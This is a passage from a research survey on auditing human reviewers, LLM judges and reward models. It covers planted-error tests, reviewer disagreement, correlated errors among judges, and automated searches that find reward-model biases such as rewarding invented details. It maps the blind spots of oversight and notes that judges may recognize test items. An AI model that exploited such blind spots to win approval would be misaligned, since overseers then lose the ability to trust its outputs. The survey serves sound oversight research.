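Estimating each error type separately makes the assumption less demanding. Suppose that 25 of the planted errors were arithmetic slips, of which reviewers found 23, and 25 were invented citations, of which they found 7. If the 12 natural errors they found were six of each type, the estimate is 6.5 natural slips and 21.4 natural invented citations, for a total of about 28 errors instead of 20. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, suggests this kind of correction for estimating which errors are common in published papers, but points out that it fails for errors that no reviewer can catch. Reviewers find none of those errors, planted or natural,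 so the formula gives zero divided by zero. The planted errors still show an auditor that the blind spot exists.

### Journal reviewers given flawed papers

Medical journals tested human reviewers with planted errors decades ago. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. In *Peer review*, an editorial about the study, Smith (1997) reported that nobody found more than five and 16% found none. The trial mainly tested whether hiding the authors' names or making reviewers sign their reports would help, and neither made a significant difference.

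A larger trial produced similar numbers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors, to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30% of the nine. Training some of the reviewers after the first paper had only a slight effect. Cochrane, an organization that pools medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and likewise concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

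These counts probably make the reviewers look somewhat worse than they were. A reviewer who finds two fatal flaws may recommend rejection without listing the rest, and in training only the verdict would count. But this can't explain all the missed errors, because reviewers who did not reject a paper found fewer errors than those who did. Reviewers most often caught biased randomization, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not.

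### When errors are rare

Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues reported this effect in laboratory searches, where people overlooked rare targets more often than common ones, even with unlimited time. Some of these misses come from answering too fast, since observers can catch them when allowed to correct their last response.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested for the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 normal ones to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of screening cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session where half the cases had cancer, and they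 missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The gap greatly affects estimates of what remains unseen. For every 12 cancers found, a miss rate of 12% implies fewer than two overlooked, while a miss rate of 30% implies about five. An auditor who plants errors in half of all items may therefore overestimate the share of errors that human reviewers normally catch. Planting errors at a realistically low rate gives reviewers much more to read, since planting 50 errors in 1% of items requires 5,000 items.

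The frequency of each type of planted error can matter as well as the total. An article from the Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, planting many arithmetic errors would not keep a human reviewer alert for invented citations.

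An LLM judge that grades each answer in a fresh session should not become more likely to miss an error after a long run of good answers. Several errors in one document might still affect its chance of catching each one. Zubeldia and colleagues found that the severity of neighboring errors had no measurable effect on a reviewer's chance of catching an error. None of their copies had only one error, so they could not tell whether the presence of other errors mattered.

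### When reviewers trust the source

People reviewing an AI model's answers usually already have an opinion of the model. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studies how that opinion affects their judgment. Its experiments work much like those with planted errors, but they use the model's own mistakes on questions with known answers.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question they stated their confidence, read an answer from GPT-4, and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. The researchers told them that most but not all of the answers were correct, and 12 of the 48 were wrong. Half of the participants also received research questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

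The lists did not help. Participants who received them were right on 73% of the questions and the others on 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them, but their confidence rose less than it did for right answers, so the research had some value. Many participants said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as support for it. Weak questions in the lists were also part of the problem. For the 12 wrong answers, experts judged only 39% of the suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert toward the truth.

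GPT-4 alone was right on 75% of the questions. A reviewer who accepted every answer would have matched that accuracy while missing every error, so an accuracy of 74% is no evidence of useful review. Auditors should therefore report the catch rate on wrong answers separately and compare the reviewer with this baseline.

In an earlier experiment, the same researchers gave 192 people four questions each and let them chat with GPT-3.5 before answering. They were right 69% of the time, significantly below the model's 75%. People who also saw the model's arguments for both possible answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

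These results seem to conflict with a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a model beat both the model and unaided people on hard questions. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the study's transcripts. On exam-style knowledge questions, conversations averaged 4.5 human turns when the final answer was correct and 5.6 when it was wrong, and people did best when they didn't talk to the model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy can beat both the model and unaided people even if participants can't spot the model's mistakes, but it protects less as models come to know more than their reviewers. The evidence is only suggestive, since harder questions could cause both longer conversations and more wrong answers. The pattern also did not appear on questions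 about long stories, where participants had too little time to read the story and rarely knew the answer themselves.

### LLM judges and code critics in 2024

Doddapaneni and colleagues found that the LLM judges of 2024 missed more than half of the planted errors on average. When GPT-4 Turbo gave each answer a score and an explanation, it left the score unchanged for 54% of answers with factual errors and 57% of those altered to break an instruction, but only 25% of those with reasoning errors, such as a wrong calculation. The judges sometimes described an error correctly in the explanation but did not lower the score.

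GPT-4 Turbo missed more of the planted errors when given a detailed grading rubric. It overlooked 73% of the factual errors and 80% of the broken instructions, but it also left the score unchanged for 96% of the harmless edits, up from 71%. The rubric appears to have made the judge less responsive to changes of any kind, perhaps partly because a small drop in quality may not show on its three-point scale. Detection improved slightly with a five-point scale.

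In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI compared human and AI reviewers of code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a code review. The researchers also asked these contractors to confirm that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, but did not strictly enforce this. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, then reviewed the altered code, spending about 50 minutes on each example. Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques, caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. The selection rule favored bugs that AI critics find difficult, so if anything it probably put the AI reviewers at a disadvantage.

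The study also shows that results on planted errors can differ from results on natural ones. Its second test set contained natural bugs, which ChatGPT had produced by itself and a person had already caught. These were typically easier to find than the planted bugs and less severe on average. Contractors preferred AI critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, but 63% of the time on natural ones. The comparison between AI critics also differed. A version of CriticGPT without an added search step missed far fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT, but its critiques of natural bugs could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. McAleese and colleagues attribute this to CriticGPT's greater caution and to ChatGPT's larger amount of training.

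Natural errors that somebody has already caught can't show what reviewers overlook. To look for missed errors, the researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a human had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The critics also reported nonexistent bugs, and critics that did so more often tended to catch more real bugs.

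### AI reviewers of scientific papers

Tests of newer models show large differences between error types. The table gives, for some of the reviewers, the share of planted errors caught in the astrophysics papers of Zubeldia and colleagues. The short prompt was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the long one had nearly a thousand lines of instructions. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers, used Claude Opus 4.7. Skepthical, which the researchers built, combines several models and always retrieves the cited papers.

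| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 9% | 56% | 33% | 49% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 22% | 80% | 74% | 67% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |

Three of these reviewers have the same overall catch rate but different weaknesses. With the long prompt, GPT-5.5 missed 82% of the misreported citations. The blind spot also varied by field, and the same model missed only 42% in the machine learning papers. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models know the machine learning literature better, and that more of the planted citation errors there needed only general knowledge to spot. An auditor who tested only machine learning papers would have badly underestimated the problem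 in astrophysics.

With the same model and tools, Claude Code caught 29% of the errors in the astrophysics papers when given the short prompt and 61% when given the long one. It wrote and ran programs to check numbers under the long prompt, but only read the paper and replied under the short one. It never downloaded a cited paper, although it could have. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) recounts an earlier example in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws in 13 papers when asked for a review but did better when asked for errors. An audit therefore applies only to the exact prompt and tools tested. A judge that does well when asked to find mistakes may do much worse under a training prompt that asks for a score out of ten.

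For most systems, under 10% of complaints about clean copies were clearly wrong. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the frontier systems, 30% of them were false for the astrophysics papers and 67% for the machine learning papers. A training run that applied a penalty for every mathematical complaint would often punish correct work. Language models and software made most of these judgments, and a person checked the matching of reviews to planted errors for only one paper.

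Catch rates from different studies are hard to compare because each depends on the errors chosen. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, alter a paper's logic so that, for example, the conclusion no longer follows from the results. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports a test of AI reviewers on 115 of these papers, each with one error. The best reviewer listed the error among the paper's weaknesses in 27% of cases. That reviewer ran on a small model, but a system using a model about fifty times larger reached only 21%. In some of the misses, the reviewer had written down the error in its working notes but left it out of the final review.

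Training depends on the score, so an error that a reviewer notices but doesn't penalize should count as a miss. A reviewer can also reject flawed work for a reason unrelated to the flaw. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses expert-checked solutions to grade separately whether a model's verdict is right and whether the error it names matches the one the expert found. Rejecting flawed work for an unrelated reason withholds the reward that time, but it is weak evidence that the reviewer will recognize the same flaw elsewhere.

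### Errors nobody planted and tests that reviewers recognize

An audit with planted errors covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. In Litvak's benchmark, the first errors inserted into psychology papers were too easy, and the AI reviewers caught nearly all of them. An audit that stopped there would have found almost no blind spots. Litvak then began deleting information as well as inserting mistakes, for instance by removing the sentence that explained how a key measurement was calculated. On the final set of 100 errors in ten papers, the best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Seven errors went undetected by every system, and all of them were omissions. One was the removal of a statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions.

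One weakness of these catch rates is that Litvak did not measure false alarms. The system that caught 71 errors made 512 comments on the ten papers, while the one that caught 30 made 125. Because making more comments should make a catch more likely, the omissions that every system missed are the study's firmest result.

Using a language model to write the errors does not solve the problem, since the model tends to insert mistakes that it already recognizes as mistakes. A policy in training can stumble on a flaw that no one has described and repeat it if the reviewer rewards it. Wen and colleagues found that a detector tuned on deliberately induced deception failed on errors that arose naturally from training. Researchers can also plant a bias in a reward model to test whether a search method recovers it, but success shows only that the method finds biases of that kind.

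Reviewers may also behave differently when they expect a test. The hospital study cannot separate this from the effect of rarity, because the radiologists in the laboratory knew both that they were in a study and that cancers were common. In the trial by Godlee and colleagues, one group of reviewers received the paper in the journal's usual way and did not know about the study. The groups did not differ significantly, which is some evidence that awareness alone matters little. But those reviewers had only one paper to read, and the result may not apply to people who label hundreds of answers a day and learn to recognize the test items.

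An LLM judge could recognize a test from the planted errors. McAleese and colleagues checked for this by training models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly, but performance improved steadily with size, so a larger judge may recognize that a bug was planted when a smaller one would not. An auditor can repeat this check with a model at least as capable as the reviewer and discard the errors it identifies as planted. Planted errors also lose their value once they are public, since later models may have seen them in training. Litvak accepts this for the psychology papers and expects that others can repeat the exercise with ten new ones.

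## Evidence from disagreement between reviewers

The auditor gives the same outputs to two or more reviewers and looks at where their verdicts differ. Unlike planting errors, this method doesn't require a list of flaws to start from, and it doesn't require a reference standard.

Disagreement between reviewers can prove that at least one of them falls below a required accuracy, even when the correct answers are unknown. Suppose two LLM judges each accept or reject the same 100 answers and differ on 30 of them. Exactly one judge is wrong on each of those 30, so together they made at least 30 errors. They can't both be 90% accurate, because that would allow only 20 errors between them. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to grades with more than two values. Its method checks whether any possible composition of the unknown answer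 key would let all the judges reach the required accuracy. If none would, at least one judge falls short, though the method does not identify which.

Disagreement sets a minimum number of errors but no useful maximum. The two judges could both be wrong about all 70 answers on which they agreed, so they could have made anywhere from 30 to 170 errors between them. The paper's demonstration is also weaker than its logic. From 25 comparisons by two graders, Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that the graders can't both be more than 50% accurate on each of the three possible grades. But the published counts are compatible with an answer key of 7 wins for the first model, 13 for the second and 5 ties, under which both graders would be more than 50% accurate on every grade.

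### Why reviewers disagree

The argument above assumes that every answer has one correct verdict. When a prompt is ambiguous, two careful reviewers can disagree without either being wrong. Reviewers can also disagree because one of them was careless that day. Disagreements are most useful for mapping blind spots when reviewers rely on different cues, for instance when one looks up the citations and the other rewards a confident tone.

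*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied how common each cause is in two datasets of human preferences. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. Among pairs on which at least one annotator had a strong view, annotators preferred different answers 39% of the time in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

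The researchers then sorted samples of these divided pairs by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Length was the most common cause, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Ambiguous prompts accounted for about a fifth in each. Mistakes in the answers, such as invented facts, contributed to only 14% and 24%, respectively. An auditor who sent every disputed pair in such data to experts would therefore spend most of the budget on questions of taste. Disputes over prompts with checkable answers should reveal more reviewer errors per label.

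Reward model scores mostly don't show when people were divided. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict HelpSteer2's scores. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they were sharply divided, and 0.86 when most of them called it a tie. An LLM judge picked a winner in 73% of the MultiPref pairs where people agreed and 76% of those where they were sharply divided. A large gap between a reward model's scores is therefore poor evidence that people would agree with it.

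Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's did not fix this. Reward models that predict a spread of scores for each answer did somewhat better. The test measured how often a model ranked a pair that annotators disagreed on as more divisive than a pair they agreed on, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary reward models scored 40% to 49%, while the best of those that predict a spread scored 62% on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2. That is still too weak to rely on for finding disputed answers.

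### Cohen's kappa

Two reviewers who both accept most answers will often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Suppose reviewers A and B judge the same 100 answers:

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **A rejects** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80% of the answers. If each had accepted 80% at random, they would have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

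κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref's annotators and 0.39 for HelpSteer2's, using a version that gives partial credit for near agreement. When three of the researchers independently sorted the same set of pairs that annotators disagreed on by cause, their kappa was just under 0.6, so the percentages for each cause are rough.

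Kappa depends on the mix of good and bad answers as well as on the reviewers. If two reviewers are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their kappa is 0.64 when half the answers are good but 0.25 when 95% are. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) discuss this paradox in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*. They also point out that kappa counts two reviewers who make the same mistake as agreeing, a flaw that matters more for finding blind spots. In a collection of texts that one of the two researchers helped to build, annotators tended to overlook the same hard-to-spot names, which raised their agreement. Likewise, kappa would still be 0.375 if 15 of the 70 answers that A and B both accepted contained invented citations.

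### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Kappa describes a pair of reviewers and doesn't show which one is better. With three or more, an auditor can estimate each reviewer's error rates separately. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the standard method for patient records, where several doctors may record different things and nobody knows the truth. Their model gives each rater a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often that rater returns each verdict for each true class. For reviewers that accept or reject answers, the procedure usually runs as follows:

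1. Treat the majority verdict on each answer as provisionally true.
2. Count how often each reviewer accepts the provisionally good answers and the provisionally bad ones.
3. From those rates and the overall share of good answers, recalculate the probability that each answer is good.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The result of Step 3 can contradict the majority verdict. Suppose, using numbers from Passonneau and Carpenter, that 20% of answers are bad. The first reviewer rejects 75% of bad answers and 40% of good ones, the second rejects 65% and 30%, and the third rejects 90% and 20%. The first two reject an answer and the third accepts it. The probability that an answer is bad and receives these verdicts is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975, and the probability that it is good and receives them is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768. The probability that this answer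 is bad is therefore only 11%. Adding a careless rater who accepts 90% of both good and bad answers would not change this result, because both figures would be multiplied by the same number.

A simplified case shows why agreement can reveal accuracy at all. Let reviewer i be right with probability pᵢ on good and bad answers alike. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate A₁₂ satisfies

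2A₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

With three reviewers, there are three such equations and three unknowns. If the pairs agree 74%, 66% and 62% of the time, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, which makes the first reviewer 90% accurate, and the other two are 80% and 70% accurate. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% fit just as well, so the auditor has to assume that the reviewers generally do better than guessing.

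The equations also assume that reviewers' errors are independent once the true class is fixed. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) identifies this as the key assumption of the Dawid–Skene model, and a shared blind spot violates it. Suppose 20% of answers contain an invented citation. Two reviewers accept all of these and make no other mistakes, while a third never errs. The first two always agree with each other, and each agrees with the third 80% of the time. Solving the equations gives 100% accuracy for both flawed reviewers and 80% for the faultless one.

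*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested the Dawid–Skene model on nine LLM judges and four datasets. The model's verdicts were 0.8 percentage points more accurate than a plain majority vote on one dataset, about equally accurate on two, and 1.3 points less accurate on the fourth.

### Estimating missed errors from overlap

When reviewers list errors instead of returning a verdict, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. If one finds n₁ errors, the other finds n₂, and m are on both lists, then

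total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

The mathematician George Pólya pointed this out for proofreaders in 1975, according to *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025). Ecologists use the same formula to estimate the size of animal populations, by marking some animals and counting how many of those turn up in a second catch.

If one reviewer finds 20 errors and a second finds 15, with 10 in common, the second reviewer caught half of the errors the first had found. If the second reviewer catches half of all errors, 15 is half of the total, so there are about 30. Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25, which leaves about 5 that both missed. The errors the first reviewer found serve the same purpose as the planted errors in the earlier estimate, so nobody has to plant any. The estimate is imprecise because the numbers are small. Catching 10 out of 20 is consistent with a true catch rate from about 27% to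 73%, so the total could plausibly be as high as 55.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose the same document also contains 20 invented citations that neither reviewer can detect. The three counts stay at 20, 15 and 10, and the formula still gives 5 missed errors when the true number is about 25.

This can happen without a complete blind spot. Suppose a document contains 50 easy errors, which each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching, and 50 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of catching. Each reviewer finds about 50 errors, and about 41 of them are the same. The formula estimates 61 errors in total, and the reviewers have found 59, so only 2 seem to remain when there are actually 41 left. Tierney (1983), in *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, warned that a model with a single detection probability for every misprint can be extremely misleading for this reason.

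The formula can also overestimate the number of missed errors. This happens when one reviewer mainly checks arithmetic and the other mainly checks sources, because they find few of the same errors. False alarms that appear on only one list have the same effect. The overlap contains no sign of errors that both reviewers always miss, so an auditor who suspects a shared blind spot can plant errors of that type and compare the catch rates with the estimate.

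### How often AI models share errors

All of these methods work better when reviewers err independently, but AI models' errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, whose questions had more options, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, as did pairs of accurate models with no known connection.

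Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure and also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Their measure has the form of kappa, but it defines chance agreement as the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy, and it uses the probability that each model gives to every option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group.

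They also had nine LLM judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as correct or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge passed more answers from models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge passed 71% of answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% from a Llama model that was clearly better on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Kim and colleagues explain that a judge generally marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given that answer itself. A policy from the judge's own family may therefore start training with many errors that the judge accepts.

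Two 2026 papers expressed the loss of independence as an effective number of judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their average error rate is as uncertain as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.4 no number of judges is worth more than 2.5. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and had a correlation of 0.39 on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, which makes them worth 2.2. Rewording the prompt barely changed this, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

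*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) included newer judges. The table gives its results on 400 pairs of answers from a reward-model benchmark. The three frontier judges from different companies were GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
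| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three plus three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All of the above | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The GPT, Claude and Grok judges erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding weak judges to strong ones gave the highest effective number of judges, because the two groups make different mistakes, but the three frontier judges alone were more accurate. The mixed panel may still be more useful to an auditor looking for blind spots, because at least one judge is more likely to object.

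Only a small part of the correlation between judges' errors seems to come from questions that are hard for everyone. Judges in Kohli's study were far from independent even on items where at least 80% of human annotators agreed, with an effective number of 2.7. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the open-weight judges found each pair, and the correlation between frontier judges on the benchmark stayed at 0.47.

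Mistakes in the answer key are harder to rule out. When a label is wrong, every judge that gets the item right appears to err, and in the same way. If three judges are each right 95% of the time and err independently, wrong labels on 3% of items will make their errors appear to have a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of labels at random hardly changed the correlation for their open-weight judges, but those judges made so many errors of their own that a few wrong labels would have little effect. For judges that are 92% accurate, some of the 0.56 could come from wrong labels.

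People appear to be more independent. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones on the same kinds of item. However, the comparison favors the humans because the annotators' majority answer was treated as correct, so a mistake that most of them made could not count as an error.

### Disagreement as a warning signal

Disagreement between reviewers is useful because it is easy to measure and picks out items the majority is more likely to get wrong. On Kohli's main dataset of 1,000 items, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 and split on 681. The majority was wrong on 37% of the split items and 9% of the unanimous ones. An expert who checked every split item would have seen about 250 of the panel's 280 errors. That would have meant checking two thirds of the dataset, so a real audit would start with the closest votes.

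Disagreement could not reveal the other 29 errors, because all nine judges gave the same wrong answer. The votes alone can't separate these errors from the 290 items that all the judges got right. If the judges had been independent, about 0.02% of unanimous items would have been wrong, instead of 9%. Among reward models, disagreement also tracks quality only on unusual outputs, so even when reviewers split, it may mean little on ordinary ones.

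The unanimous errors matter most for training, because a bad answer gets the full reward when the whole panel accepts it but can get less when the panel splits. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, make a similar argument about AI systems that do research. They expect optimization for human approval to leave mostly the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. The panel could then disagree less often during training while its verdicts get worse.

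Wrong rejections overlap as well. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) compared four judges from different companies and found that when one rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. The same doubt about one category of question also appeared in the majority vote of five judges.

A low average correlation doesn't prove safety either. Hossain and colleagues show that when a blind spot affects only some judges, the measured correlation can fall while majority verdicts become less reliable. They recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find shared mistakes and choose a voting rule. *JuryProbe* (2026) looks for altered factual claims that several judges all accept, and checks the riskiest acceptances against sources.

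The simplest safeguard is to use part of the labeling budget on answers that every reviewer accepted. If 9% of those answers are bad, as in Kohli's unanimous items, a random sample of 30 has a 94% chance of containing at least one bad answer. Another LLM judge should not supply the labels, since it would probably share the panel's blind spot.

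## Matched-pair tests that name a reviewer's biases

Counterfactual pairs can show which feature of an answer made a verdict doubtful, whereas disagreement between reviewers shows only which verdicts are doubtful. The auditor has a language model rewrite an answer to change one attribute, then gives both versions to the reviewer. If the version with the attribute scores higher on average over many pairs, the reviewer rewards that attribute. The auditor can then name the fault, which is not possible from a single bad answer with a high score.

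Unmatched comparisons are easier to run but less reliable, because ordinary answers that have the attribute usually differ in other ways from those that lack it. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) give the example of a dataset in which negative texts also contain more typos. A reward model that penalizes only typos would appear to penalize negativity. They measured several leading reward models both ways and found much larger effects for length in the unmatched comparison. They suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of unmatched comparisons.

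### When a preference counts as a bias

A reward model that prefers clear answers to muddled ones is doing its job, so a preference alone is not a fault. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, therefore compare the reward model with a stronger LLM judge. For an attribute A, they measure two quantities over many counterfactual pairs:

R(A) = average of (score of the version with A − score of the version without A)

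J(A) = share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with A, counting ties as half

An attribute A is a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5, meaning the reward model favors it and the judge disfavors it.

They audited Skywork-V2-8B, which at the time led RewardBench 2, a public ranking of reward models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge. Skywork-V2-8B is a Bradley–Terry model, so when two answers' scores differ by d points, it predicts that a person will prefer the higher-scoring one with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). That probability is 73% for a gap of 1 point and 92% for a gap of 2.5 points.

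### The search loop

The auditor still needs attributes to test. Wang and colleagues let language models suggest them, one topic at a time, for 20 topics such as Python debugging, political opinions and conspiracy theories. Language models also wrote the user prompts for each topic. The search then runs as follows:

1. Six open models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. A language model looks for features that are more common in the high-scoring answers. Its instructions do not mention bias, so that it doesn't simply list the biases it has read about. After merging similar suggestions, the search starts with 64 candidates.
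2. A rewriting model adds each candidate attribute to a batch of answers, which gives estimates of R(A) and J(A).
3. The search keeps the candidates with the best combinations of high R(A) and low J(A).
4. A language model proposes four variations of each survivor, and the search returns to step 2, for five rounds of testing in all.
5. The final candidates face held-out prompts, with rewrites by three models from different companies. The researchers apply a strict significance threshold, then remove duplicates and harmless attributes by hand.

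Seventeen candidates from 7 of the 20 topics survived. On a separate test set, 10 of them were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows six of those 10, with ranges across the three rewriting models.

| Attribute added | Topic | Change in score | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% |
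| Unsourced quotation from a named official | Made-up events | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8–18% |
| Claim to learn continuously from interactions | The model's own consciousness | +0.57 to +0.95 | 11–12% |
| Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17–26% |
| Encouragement to gather evidence | Conspiracy theories | −0.17 to +2.08 | 11–55% |
| Common mistakes that get people caught | Unethical requests | +0.12 to +1.87 | 21–57% |

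The evidence for the last two rows is weaker than for the rest. The test required rewrites from two of the three models to show the reward model's preference and rewrites from two to show the judge's dislike, but they didn't have to be the same two. For these attributes, only GPT-5 mini's rewrites clearly showed both. GPT-5 mini also wrote all the rewrites during the search, so the search may have selected attributes that suited its way of editing. Eight confirmed biases would be a more cautious count.

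### Why triple spacing was hard to find

None of the sampled answers contained triple spaces. The search reached them because one answer had a typo, which led a language model to suggest "minor spelling or typographical errors". The reward model gave lower scores to answers with these errors. The next variation was repeated words, which lowered scores even more. The one after that was extra spacing, which raised scores, and the search then moved from extra spacing to triple spacing.

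Wang and colleagues then tested triple spacing on all 20 topics. It clearly raised the score in 11 and clearly lowered it in seven. The effect ranged from +2.37 points for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails but averaged only 0.07 across all topics, so an auditor who pooled them would have concluded that spacing didn't affect the score. The same reward model gave higher scores to lists in how-to guides but not in a broad mixture of prompts. An entry in a blind-spot map should therefore name the kind of prompt as well as the attribute.

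A description of a bias can pass every test and still be too narrow. The search found that the reward model gave higher scores to unsourced quotations from officials in answers about events that never happened. The researchers suspected a more general fault and wrote their own attribute asking for specific false details that were not obviously wrong. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 points, about twice as much as the quotations did, but the judge preferred the answers with them in only 16% of pairs. If a developer had trained the reward model to reject invented quotations, it might still have rewarded invented dates and places.

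### Biases that the search misses

Wang and colleagues planted biases to estimate how many the proposal step overlooks. They made two copies of one reward model's scores. In one copy they added a bonus to every answer with a chosen attribute, and in the other they subtracted the same amount from those answers. They also added random noise to both copies. The attributes were section headings, lists, and openings such as "Sure".

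The proposal step often suggested the right attribute even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. This offers limited reassurance because anyone would suggest these attributes first, and the researchers infer that the language model was not relying only on differences between high-scoring and low-scoring answers. Nobody has run the same test with an attribute as odd as triple spacing.

Success depended heavily on how common the attribute was, and was highest when a substantial share of the sampled answers had the attribute and a substantial share did not. Each setting had only ten trials, so the exact rates are uncertain. Because a model can't identify a feature that never appears in the samples, the step is weakest for flaws that the starting policy rarely produces, and these can still grow under heavy optimization.

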